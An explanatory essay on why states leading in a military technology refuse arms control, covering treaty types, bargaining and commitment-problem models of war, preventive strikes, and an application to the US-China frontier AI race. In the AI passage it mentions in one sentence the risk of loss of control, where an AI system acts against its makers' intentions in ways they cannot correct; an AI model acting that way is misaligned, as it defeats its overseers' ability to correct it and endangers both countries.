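# Why leading states refuse arms control when relative power is shifting fast

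## Arms control and the puzzle of why it is refused

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the making, testing, holding or use of some military capability. Rivals have made such agreements about battleships, nuclear missiles, missile defences and chemical weapons. More often they have made none, and the state that is ahead in a new military technology has often been the one to refuse, even when an arms race was likely to be expensive and dangerous for both sides. Political scientists explain such refusals largely with theories first built to explain war, because in both cases governments enter a wasteful contest when they could have agreed on its result beforehand.

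The best-known definition of arms control, written in 1961 by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, is broader. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for (quoted in Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021). It therefore includes telephone hotlines and other safeguards against accidental war, which do not limit any weapons. Robert Bowie, writing in the same years, required only an agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability, a definition Michael Krepon revisited in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Bowie's definition suits the question of refusal better, because a leading state gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline but may lose its lead by accepting a limit on weapons.

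None of these definitions requires goodwill. *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) described military preparations, and even war, as nonzero-sum, meaning that one side's loss need not be the other's gain, so enemies can have something to trade. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated one of their most important missile treaties while relations were tense. Each side needs to believe that the other sees a benefit in the deal, which is much less demanding than trust.

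### The forms a limit can take

Arms limits differ in how they affect an existing lead. A freeze preserves it by holding both sides at their current levels. Under the Interim Agreement of 1972, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building new launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a catalogue of treaties prepared for the US Congress, lists 1,054 American launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones at that date. Congress objected to this gap and demanded equal limits in every later agreement.

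A ceiling lets each side build up to a set maximum. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each superpower 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by 1981. An equal ceiling lets a state that is behind catch up, but in 1979 both sides were already near the limit, and some critics complained that the treaty would curb nothing. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

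An arms treaty with a fixed ratio formalizes the gap between the two sides' forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan with a substantial advantage close to home.

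A full ban removes both a capability and any lead one side has in it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union, which had more of these missiles, agreed to destroy about 1,750 and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A test ban limits how much states can improve their weapons. They keep the weapons they have but cannot test new designs, which tends to favour the states that have already tested the most. The main example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the US Senate rejected in 1999.

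A moratorium is a pause that a state can declare and end on its own. The United States and Russia each suspended nuclear testing this way before the 1996 treaty, according to EUNPDC's *How to control?*, a chapter in a European course on arms control. The chapter also mentions that a state may use a moratorium to hold off a rival's programme until its own capabilities have grown, and then end the moratorium.

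### Relative power and the direction of a lead

Relative power is what a state could expect to win from a rival in a war, and so what it can demand in bargaining, even if no war happens. If two governments both expect that fighting would leave one of them with most of a disputed territory, that government can demand most of it in negotiations, and the other has little to gain by holding out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat arming as a way for a state to improve its prospects in war and thereby its power to coerce. A power shift is a change in relative power from one round of bargaining to the next.

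The leader is the state ahead in the capability that a limit would cover, and the challenger is the state behind in it, regardless of the overall balance between them. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union led in large land-based missiles, while the United States led in heavy bombers and in warheads on submarines, so each was the leader in some weapons and the challenger in others.

Whether the lead is growing or shrinking also matters. Suppose everything in dispute between two states is worth 100, and the leader can claim 60 of it today.

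- If its lead is growing, it may be able to claim 80 in a few years. A freeze that held it at 60 would cost it 20.
- If the challenger is overtaking it, it may be able to claim only 45 in a few years. A freeze that held it at 60 would save it 15.
- The challenger can claim 40 today. A freeze protects it from a leader that is pulling away, and deprives it of gains if it is the one catching up.

The same proposal can therefore require a leading state to give up a growing lead or help it preserve a shrinking one. It is hard to predict how the state will respond without knowing whether it expects its lead to grow or shrink, and the two governments may disagree about that.

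### The puzzle in numbers

For example, a leader whose lead is growing might be able to claim 60 out of 100 now, leaving its rival 40. A new weapon would raise the leader's claim to 80, but it would cost the leader 5 to build, and the rival would have to spend 5 on its response. After the race, the leader would have 75 (80 minus 5) and the rival would have 15 (20 minus 5). Together they would hold 90, having spent the other 10 on arms.

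Now suppose the leader agrees not to build, and the rival concedes a larger share anyway. The leader does better than in the race with any share above 75, and the rival does better with any share above 15, which leaves the leader less than 85. Any split that gives the leader between 75 and 85 is therefore better for both than the race.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, before the new weapon | 60 | 40 | 100 |
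| Leader builds, rival responds | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Leader does not build, rival concedes 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The missing 10 is the bargaining surplus, the amount two rivals together save by settling instead of fighting or arming. It grows with the cost of the race. If each side had to spend 15 instead of 5, the leader would still build without a deal, since building would leave it with 65 rather than 60, but both sides would now prefer any settlement that gave the leader between 65 and 95. By this logic, the most expensive arms races should be the easiest to settle. Yet the Cold War race was, in Coe and Vaynman's judgement, the most expensive and most dangerous in history, and the superpowers signed relatively few agreements to restrain it.

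A leader that cares only about its share will turn down an offer to stop at 60 and 40 if it could get 75 by building. The puzzle is why the two states do not then agree on compensation for the leader. The rival could offer territory, better trade terms, or a limit on something that it does well itself.

This simplified example assumes that both governments know the numbers, can divide whatever they are disputing, and will keep their word. It also assumes that there is a surplus to share. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) notes that some scholars and officials reject this last assumption. They think that a state will always want its security guaranteed, that only superior arms or very good defences can guarantee it, and that treaties merely record what powerful states already meant to do. On this view, the 5 that the leader spends on the weapon is not wasted, because it buys safety.

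### What arming costs, and how seldom states limit it

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare". They argue that this makes arming a deeper puzzle than war, because most states are at peace most of the time, yet nearly all of them arm. They put the cost of the world's militaries in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output. They estimate that even half that sum would end world poverty, supply bed nets to everyone at risk from mosquito-borne disease, find and treat every untreated case of HIV, and raise world spending on research by half.

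In *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives a more recent total of $2,887 billion for 2025, or 2.5% of world output, after eleven consecutive years of increases. The two totals come from different compilers, so the difference between them does not show how spending has changed. Both also overstate what arms control could save, because states under a treaty would still keep armies, and military budgets pay for salaries, fuel and administration as well as weapons. SIPRI warns that armaments usually account for only a minority of the spending.

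Failure to agree on arms limits has nonetheless been expensive. Coe and Vaynman study three cases in which governments tried to negotiate limits: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Arms control agreements are rare. Vaynman has counted about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count is generous because it includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Even signed treaties may change little. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to alter its planned nuclear forces significantly.

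The record improves with time, since states made most of their agreements after 1950, but it can also go backwards. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries then had no bilateral limit on their offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades. They had only a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

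The question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The United States leads and China is its nearest challenger. They are also the world's two largest military spenders, at $954 billion and $336 billion in 2025 by SIPRI's count. AI is useful in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons design, and it is improving quickly, so a lead in AI might become a lead in relative power within a few years. A race also risks loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct, and neither country could count on escaping the consequences. A limit might therefore benefit both countries greatly, but it would require the United States to hold back while it is ahead. EUNPDC finds that states have seldom limited a military technology before deploying it, because they are reluctant to give up a possible advantage. It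 counts only one such agreement still in force, the treaty that keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space. The American and Chinese presidents did discuss AI in 2026.

### The candidate answers

One answer is that the rival cannot credibly commit to the deal. In the deal described earlier, the leader gives up the weapon and receives 80. Without the weapon, it has only enough relative power to claim 60, so the rival will be tempted to take its concessions back. A leader that foresees this will build the weapon. This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer the deal, but it fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. James Fearon and Robert Powell built their models of war on the same problem.

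States may refuse arms control because of the transparency–security trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a state can dispel the fear of secret cheating, which seems the obvious reason to refuse a limit, by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors see more than the banned weapon, and whatever else they learn may help their own side in a war.

Governments may also refuse arms control because they want an advantage. Maurer shows that states often treat negotiations as another way to compete, seeking stricter limits on the rival than on themselves. A leading state with that aim will reject terms that would remove its edge. Coe and Vaynman object that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out a deal. Their objection is strong if the rival's concessions would be as good as the weapon,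 but weaker if the government wants the weapon in case those concessions don't last. In the latter case, this explanation starts to overlap with the commitment problem.

The remaining possible explanation is domestic politics. A president who negotiates an agreement must also win support for it at home from legislators, the armed services and voters, who may each have reasons to prefer the weapon. The Senate's rejection of the test ban shows that this can fail even after the agreement has been reached abroad. Coe and Vaynman treat such opposition as secondary, arguing that hawks would have little to object to if inspection could be thorough and safe. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role, but mainly as a cause of agreements. A change of leader or unrest in a rival state makes outsiders less sure that it would cheat, which can be enough to make a closely monitored deal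 worth the risk.

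## The commitment problem and preventive war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the commitment problem its standard form. He assumed that states are rational and act as single decision-makers, and asked what could stop two of them from settling a dispute without a war.

### Why a settlement should exist

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

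Fearon shows that there is generally a settlement both states prefer to war. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the value of what they are disputing. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B would rather concede any share below p + b than fight. The gap between these limits, called the bargaining surplus, is a + b, the combined cost of the war. The result requires that the states can divide what they are disputing and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

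Several familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. A government may expect to gain from a war, but it could gain more from a settlement. Without a world government, nobody will punish an aggressor, but that alone does not make aggression worthwhile. Even fear of a rising rival is not enough, because the rival, while still weak, has good reason to offer concessions that would make an attack unnecessary. Fearon concludes that private information and commitment problems are the two main reasons rational governments might still fail to settle.

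### Private information

If both states in the $100 example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Rational governments with the same evidence should make the same estimate, so they must disagree because one knows something the other does not. They could in principle share what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its own strength and to doubt the other's claims.

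Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have failed.

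Secrecy alone cannot explain why some rivals fight even after learning a great deal about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more confident about what Hitler wanted, because he wanted more than Britain would concede. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by secrecy. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually had a good idea of the other's strength and determination.

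### Two years of bargaining

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B dispute a port whose revenue is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war would cost each side 0.1, once, and the winner would keep the port for both years. A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% next year, and both governments know this.

If A attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it waits, the most B can offer this year is the entire revenue, 1. Next year B will be strong and could expect 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, from fighting over the remaining revenue. B won't accept less than that in negotiations, so A will get at most 0.3. The best peace A can count on is therefore worth 1.3, so A attacks.

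Both sides would prefer some settlements to war. If A took 0.8 of the revenue each year, it would have 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it expects from war, and B would have 0.4 instead of 0.3. But next year B could get at least 0.7 instead of the promised 0.2, and no court or police force could make it keep its word.

With a smaller power shift, the two sides can reach a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%. War now is worth 1.1 to A, and peace could be worth as much as 1.5. For example, B could let A have 0.8 this year and 0.4 next year. A would end up with 1.2 and B with 0.8, and neither could do better by fighting in either year.

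| A's chance of winning | From 0.8 to 0.2 | From 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What A expects from war now | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Most that B can give A this year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Most that A can get next year | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best peace for A | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Result | A attacks | A deal exists |

In both cases, B can compensate A in advance for B's future strength. When the power shift is large, however, B cannot offer enough, because the most it can give A is the whole of this year's revenue. With the larger shift, a deal would become possible if war cost each side at least 0.2 instead of 0.1.

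### Fear of the peace to come

B does not attack A in the second year of this example, since A will accept a small share without a fight. Fearon emphasizes that a declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and the attacker need not believe that the rival plans to attack.

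Some definitions of preventive war are narrower than others. The US Defense Department's, which Lindley (2006) quotes in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, requires a belief that war is inevitable and that delay would increase the risk. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, includes both the fear of a later war on worse terms and the fear of losing bargaining power and facing ever larger demands.

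Germany and Austria-Hungary had both kinds of fear in 1914. German generals thought they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Fearon describes a less direct danger, that a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone. Austria-Hungary would have to accept this policy even though it might destabilize the empire at home.

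Russia had a reason to promise restraint, since it did not want to be attacked while it was still relatively weak. But in Fearon's view, such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would be tempted to pursue one. Fearon does not think this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it would not.

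### Distrust and indivisible stakes

A commitment problem differs from ordinary distrust, in which governments often worry that a rival is greedier than it admits or that its intentions will change. In Fearon's argument, each side fully understands the other's motives and knows that the other would like to avoid a war. The problem arises even if the rising state is neither dishonest nor unusually ambitious. It only has to want a larger share next year, when it will be able to get one.

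Fearon illustrates this with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, oil sellers would have competed less, and the price would probably have risen whatever Saddam Hussein intended at the time. Better intelligence about him, or a warmer relationship, would not have removed the incentive to raise the price. Distrust can still make a commitment problem worse, because a state that expects its rival to use new strength aggressively has more to fear from waiting.

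Some disputes seem impossible to settle because the states cannot divide what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war in principle but thinks they rarely do, since governments can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

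Powell argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war over something that cannot be divided, the two states could instead hold a lottery that gives A the same 60% chance. Both should prefer the lottery, because it offers the same odds as a war without the destruction. But the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway.

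Governments may also refuse to give something up because it is a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A concession of this kind itself shifts power away from the state that makes it, which also makes it hard to bargain over weapons.

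### Pre-emption and the prisoner's dilemma

A government launches a pre-emptive attack to gain the advantage of striking first when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive attack responds to a gradual or future loss of power, and the enemy may have no plans to attack. Levy notes that states launching a pre-emptive attack would rather have no war at all, while those launching a preventive one want a war soon because they expect a worse war, or worse terms, later. They may still want the other side to appear responsible, as German leaders did in 1914 when they insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

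Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to shoot. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In many prisoner's dilemmas, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

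Between states, the advantage of striking first must be large to rule out every stable settlement. The difference between state A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if state B does must be greater than the combined cost of the war. If war costs each side 10 percent of the value of what is in dispute, the difference must exceed 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thinks these advantages more often make other problems harder to solve, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

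The incentives in the port example differ from those in a prisoner's dilemma, where A would still want to cheat if an outside power forced B to keep its promise, and cheating would be safer. With the same guarantee in the port example, A would gladly keep the peace. Only B has a reason to break the agreement over the port, and only next year, when A will be less able to punish it.

Powell finds a common cause behind pre-emptive attacks, preventive wars and disputes over sources of power. In each, a state that holds back now will soon be in a much weaker position. The change could come within hours for a state considering pre-emption, if its enemy strikes first, but might take years for one considering a preventive war.

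### How large and how fast

Powell states a general condition for when bargaining breaks down: the power shift from one period to the next must be larger than the bargaining surplus. To measure both in the same units, he asks how much each state could secure for itself by fighting. Call this amount M. If B is the rising state, V is the value of everything that the two sides have left to divide, and d is the weight that governments give to next year's gains compared with this year's, then they will fail to settle if

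d × M(B, next year) − M(B, this year) > V − [M(A, this year) + M(B, this year)].

The left side is the power shift, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the first version of the port example, next year's revenue counts as much as this year's, so d is 1. B could secure 0.3 by fighting this year and 0.7 by fighting next year, a rise of 0.4. The total revenue is 2, and by fighting now A could secure 1.5 and B 0.3, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. The power shift is larger than the surplus, so A attacks. In the version with the smaller power shift, B could secure 0.7 this year but only 0.5 next year, because half the revenue is gone by then, so the condition does not hold and a deal is possible.

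The speed of the shift matters because B can pay A a little at a time if B's strength grows slowly. Suppose the port produces revenue for three years and A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%. War in the first year is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 2.0, to A.

- If A's chance falls to 30% by the second year, B will then be able to secure 1.3 of the remaining revenue by fighting. That leaves A at most 0.7, or 1.7 with the first year's revenue. A attacks.
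- If A's chance falls to 50% in the second year and 30% in the third, B will be able to secure only 0.9 by fighting in the second year. That leaves A up to 1.1, or 2.1 in total, so a deal is possible.

State A ends up equally weak either way, but if its decline is gradual, it is still strong enough in the second year to insist on a fair share of what remains.

Levy adds practical reasons for governments to worry about how fast a rival is growing. They rarely know how strong a rival will eventually become, so they may treat its rapid growth as a sign that it will grow much stronger. Rapid growth also leaves a declining state less time to build up its own forces, find allies or come to terms with its rival. A government's response also depends on whether it expects the change to last. In the mid-1930s, Britain expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, which was a large part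 of the case for appeasement.

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that a slow but persistent shift in power can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. A state that loses a little power every year may be able to accept each year's loss but not the total.

Fearon's own model also makes war possible after quite a modest change. The dispute in it has no end date, the winner of a war keeps everything from then on, and the rising state makes all the demands. If that state's chance of winning rises permanently from p₁ to p₂, and war costs the declining state c, the declining state attacks when

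d × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − d)².

Suppose that d is 0.9, so each year counts for 10% less than the year before, and that a war would cost the declining state a full year's revenue. A rise in the rival's chance of winning from 40% to 50% would then be enough to cause a war. The cost is large compared with any single year's revenue, but small compared with a permanent loss of bargaining power. In reality, a government would be more willing to wait if it expected the dispute to end or the rival to settle for less than it could demand.

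### When a state can choose whether to rise

The port example treats the change in relative power as outside the states' control. That fits population growth or an industrial boom, which a government can't easily stop. But a rising state has a lot to lose from a preventive attack, and Fearon notes that it may be better off limiting its own new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, for example, a great power that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

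*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investments, which governments choose to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from investing, and there is peace.

In the two-year example, suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 20% only if B builds a new weapon, and that A can see the work in time to attack. If B starts building, A will attack while B is still weak, and B can expect 2 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.3, minus whatever it has spent on the weapon. B could get 0.3 by fighting without building anything, so it should never accept a settlement worth less than that. B therefore gains nothing by starting to build, and A never has to attack.

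Secrecy changes this, because B can present A with a fait accompli if it finishes the weapon before A notices. Suppose A now gets 0.8 of each year's revenue and B gets 0.2. If B has no secret programme, this division continues and A gets 1.6 over two years. If B has one, A gets 0.8 this year and at most 0.3 next year, for a total of at most 1.1. Attacking now would give A 1.5. A therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that B has a secret programme is more than one in five.

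On these numbers, A may attack even though it thinks B is probably innocent. Debs and Monteiro find that states may strike without conclusive evidence that their rival is arming. One example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, describes as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

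When a state shifts power by arming, a commitment problem leads to war only in combination with uncertainty, a condition the simple theory omits. The threat of attack also cannot deter a project, whether a reactor or an AI system, if rivals cannot find and destroy it in time.

Uncertainty about the future can also favour peace. In the basic models, both governments know exactly how relative power will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) instead assumes that states must estimate future changes from past and present capabilities. In this model, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in the basic models. A state that does not know how strong its rival will become may have a reason to wait, although uncertainty about whether the rival is secretly arming can be a reason to attack.

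### How often power shifts lead to war

Historians have often found preventive motives behind wars. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy is more cautious: he can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, so he prefers to treat it as one cause among several.

Lindley examined 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties, and estimates that 29% were preventive or pre-emptive. The estimate ranges from 19% to 33% depending on how he classified the wars. The share was 15–18% in the nineteenth century and 30–39% after 1945. The states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked.

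His method is rough. He generally classified a war as preventive or pre-emptive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His data do not show how imminent a threat was, so he cannot separate the two kinds. The rule could also miss preventive wars started by states that wanted to change the status quo. Because he started with a list of wars, his figures don't show how many power shifts ended peacefully.

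Two statistical studies of whether the preventive motive makes war more likely reached different results. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, devised a measure of the motive and found that it was often present when pairs of states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model to estimate the future strength that leaders would expect each state to have. They found that a state was more likely to be attacked if its expected chance of winning a future war had risen.

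Bell and Johnson's measure is closer to the theory, because a government deciding whether to attack can only act on what it expects. But even a good measure of expectations might show a weak effect. Most power shifts are probably smaller than the bargaining surplus, so they should not cause a war. If Debs and Monteiro are right, states also avoid some of the most dangerous investments because they fear an attack, so those cases never appear in the data.

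The data also miss some of the most important changes. Levy points out that standard measures such as population, steel production and army size tend to change gradually. They do not capture sudden jumps, like the completion of Russia's railway across Siberia, which worried Japan in 1904, or Iraq's nuclear programme. New military technology often causes such jumps, so the statistics are a poor guide to how governments respond to it.

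Domestic politics may partly explain why power shifts have only sometimes led to war, a pattern Schweller (1992) noted in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*. He claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. Their voters may consider an unprovoked attack immoral, and an elected leader who starts a war has to bear the political damage, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. But people often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which could make leaders of a declining state more willing to fight.

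### China's bomb and Iraq's reactor

A rival's first nuclear weapon is the clearest example of a sudden jump in military power. Levy thinks a limited power shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses such a threshold. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but the United States again did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

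The theory can account for this restraint. The United States already had a very large nuclear arsenal, and a single Chinese test did not come close to matching it, so American relative power was likely to fall much more slowly than the word "threshold" suggests. An attack could also have led to a major war, and China might have rebuilt what it lost. In Powell's terms, the power shift was probably smaller than the surplus from avoiding a war. But the case is weak evidence for the theory, because a democratic government's reluctance to start an unprovoked war would also explain why the United States did not attack.

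Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israel was much smaller than the United States, and an Iraqi bomb would have been a far greater danger to it. Israel could also destroy the reactor with a single air raid instead of a war, and Iraq was poorly placed to retaliate because it was already fighting Iran.

The small losses from a raid make an attack more likely for a given shift in power. In the two-year example, suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A can expect 1.3 from an attack and up to 1.4 from peace, so a deal is possible. If each side loses only 0.01, an attack is worth 1.39 and peace at most 1.31. The example describes a war for everything in dispute rather than a raid on a reactor, but the reasoning is similar. A state that can stop its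 rival's rise with small losses has less to gain from negotiating.

Osirak also shows that the threat of attack can fail to deter even a visible project. Israel could see the reactor, but what Iraq intended to do with it was uncertain, because a reactor can serve research as well as a weapons programme and Iraq insisted that this one was peaceful.

Levy argues that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Israel's raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. By 1990, the United States feared an Iraqi bomb, and American leaders used that fear to justify war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In 2007, Israel bombed another suspected nuclear facility, this time in Syria.

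## Why a state that is ahead turns down a limit

A weapon costs money, but it also lets its owner demand more in later disputes. A state that accepts a limit on a weapon therefore gives up some future bargaining power, including the power to make its rival honour the limit.

### Bargaining over power

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this kind of bargain using territory. In each round, one state demands a new division of the land, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The more land a state held in the previous round, the better its chance of winning. Each concession therefore makes the next demand harder to resist, but Fearon finds that states usually concede anyway, a little land at a time, because no single piece is worth a war.

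States are much more reluctant to give up sources of power than other things. For example, suppose states value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, and a war would cost the weaker state a full year's income from the whole territory. If land had no effect on military strength, the stronger state could immediately demand 10% of the territory beyond the share that matched its chance of winning. If every 1% of the land adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, it can demand only an extra 1% in the first round and needs ten rounds to gain the full 10%.

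This peaceful result depends on power changing gradually. Suppose a river separates two capitals, and an army that crosses it can quickly conquer the other side. A state might fight rather than give up its riverbank, because without it the state could not resist whatever its rival demanded next. The rival would like to promise to stop there, but once across the river it would have good reason to ask for more.

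Weapons differ in a similar way. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that two navies can give up warships a few at a time, but a country's first nuclear weapon suddenly changes its power. Fearon adds that a government that cares enough about the future may refuse even a small concession if it can't be made smaller.

### The leader's argument

A leader whose lead is growing can reason as follows:

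1. Without a limit, its position will improve.
2. It should therefore stop only if the challenger pays it for the gains it gives up.
3. Once it has stopped, the challenger will have reason to stop paying.
4. It could respond by resuming work, but this will fail if the challenger has caught up in the meantime.
5. It should therefore refuse the limit.

In the earlier example, a new weapon would raise the leader's claim from 60 to 80 out of 100 and cost each state 5. Now suppose the two states divide 100 every year for four years, and the weapon takes a year to build.

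If the leader builds immediately, it gets 55 in the first year (60 minus 5) and 80 in each of the next three, for a total of 295. The rival gets 95. Both would prefer a deal in which the leader does not build but still gets 80 a year from the second year on. The leader would then get 300 and the rival 100.

But in the second year the leader has no weapon and can claim only 60. If the rival refuses to hand over what it promised and the leader starts building then, the leader ends up with 275 and the rival with 115. That is 15 more than the rival would get by keeping its promise, so the leader has no reason to believe the promise.

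The rival could instead make concessions each year in return for that year's restraint. Suppose it lets the leader have 82 in each of the first two years, 76 in the third and 60 in the last, when it would be too late for the leader to benefit from a new weapon. The leader again gets 300. If the rival stops making these concessions early, the leader starts building, and the rival ends up worse off than if it had continued. The rival must also be able to see whether the leader is building, so that it can withhold the concessions if it is.

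Yearly payments work only if the leader can still build a useful weapon after a pause. Suppose the rival catches up during the first year, so that the weapon would no longer improve the leader's position. The leader could then claim only 60 a year from the second year on. Even if the rival gave it all 100 in the first year, the leader would get only 280 in total, so it builds the weapon immediately.

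| What the leader gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds immediately | 55 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 295 |
| It waits, the rival breaks its promise, and it builds a year late | 60 | 55 | 80 | 80 | 275 |
| The rival pays for each year's restraint | 82 | 82 | 76 | 60 | 300 |
| The rival pays all it can in year 1, then catches up | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 280 |

Several changes would make a deal possible even with a rival that could catch up:

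- **A smaller power shift.** If the weapon raised the leader's claim to only 70, building would be worth 265, and a large payment in the first year could make up for that.
- **A limit on the rival's work too.** If the rival could not catch up, the leader could still resume building, and yearly payments would work again.
- **Payment in power.** The rival could scrap some of its own weapons until the leader could claim 80 without building anything. It would then be too weak to take its concessions back.

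### How well the premises hold up

The leader may be wrong to expect its position to improve. If the rival's response fully offset the new weapon, the leader would have spent 5 for nothing. The rival might also threaten to attack before the weapon was ready. Debs and Monteiro argue that such a threat can deter a project that rivals can see. Chadefaux suspects that governments often hold back for such reasons without negotiating, so restraint may be more common than the list of treaties suggests. But a leader has less to fear if its rival can neither copy the weapon nor find and destroy it.

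A leading state might also stop building without compensation if it thought the race was dangerous enough. In the four-year example, building gives it 55 more than a permanent freeze at 60 would, so it would have to think the risks outweighed that gain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers do not see the danger as that serious. Cold War leaders did not feel the threat of nuclear war until the Cuban missile crisis, and he sees no comparable shock in today's rivalries.

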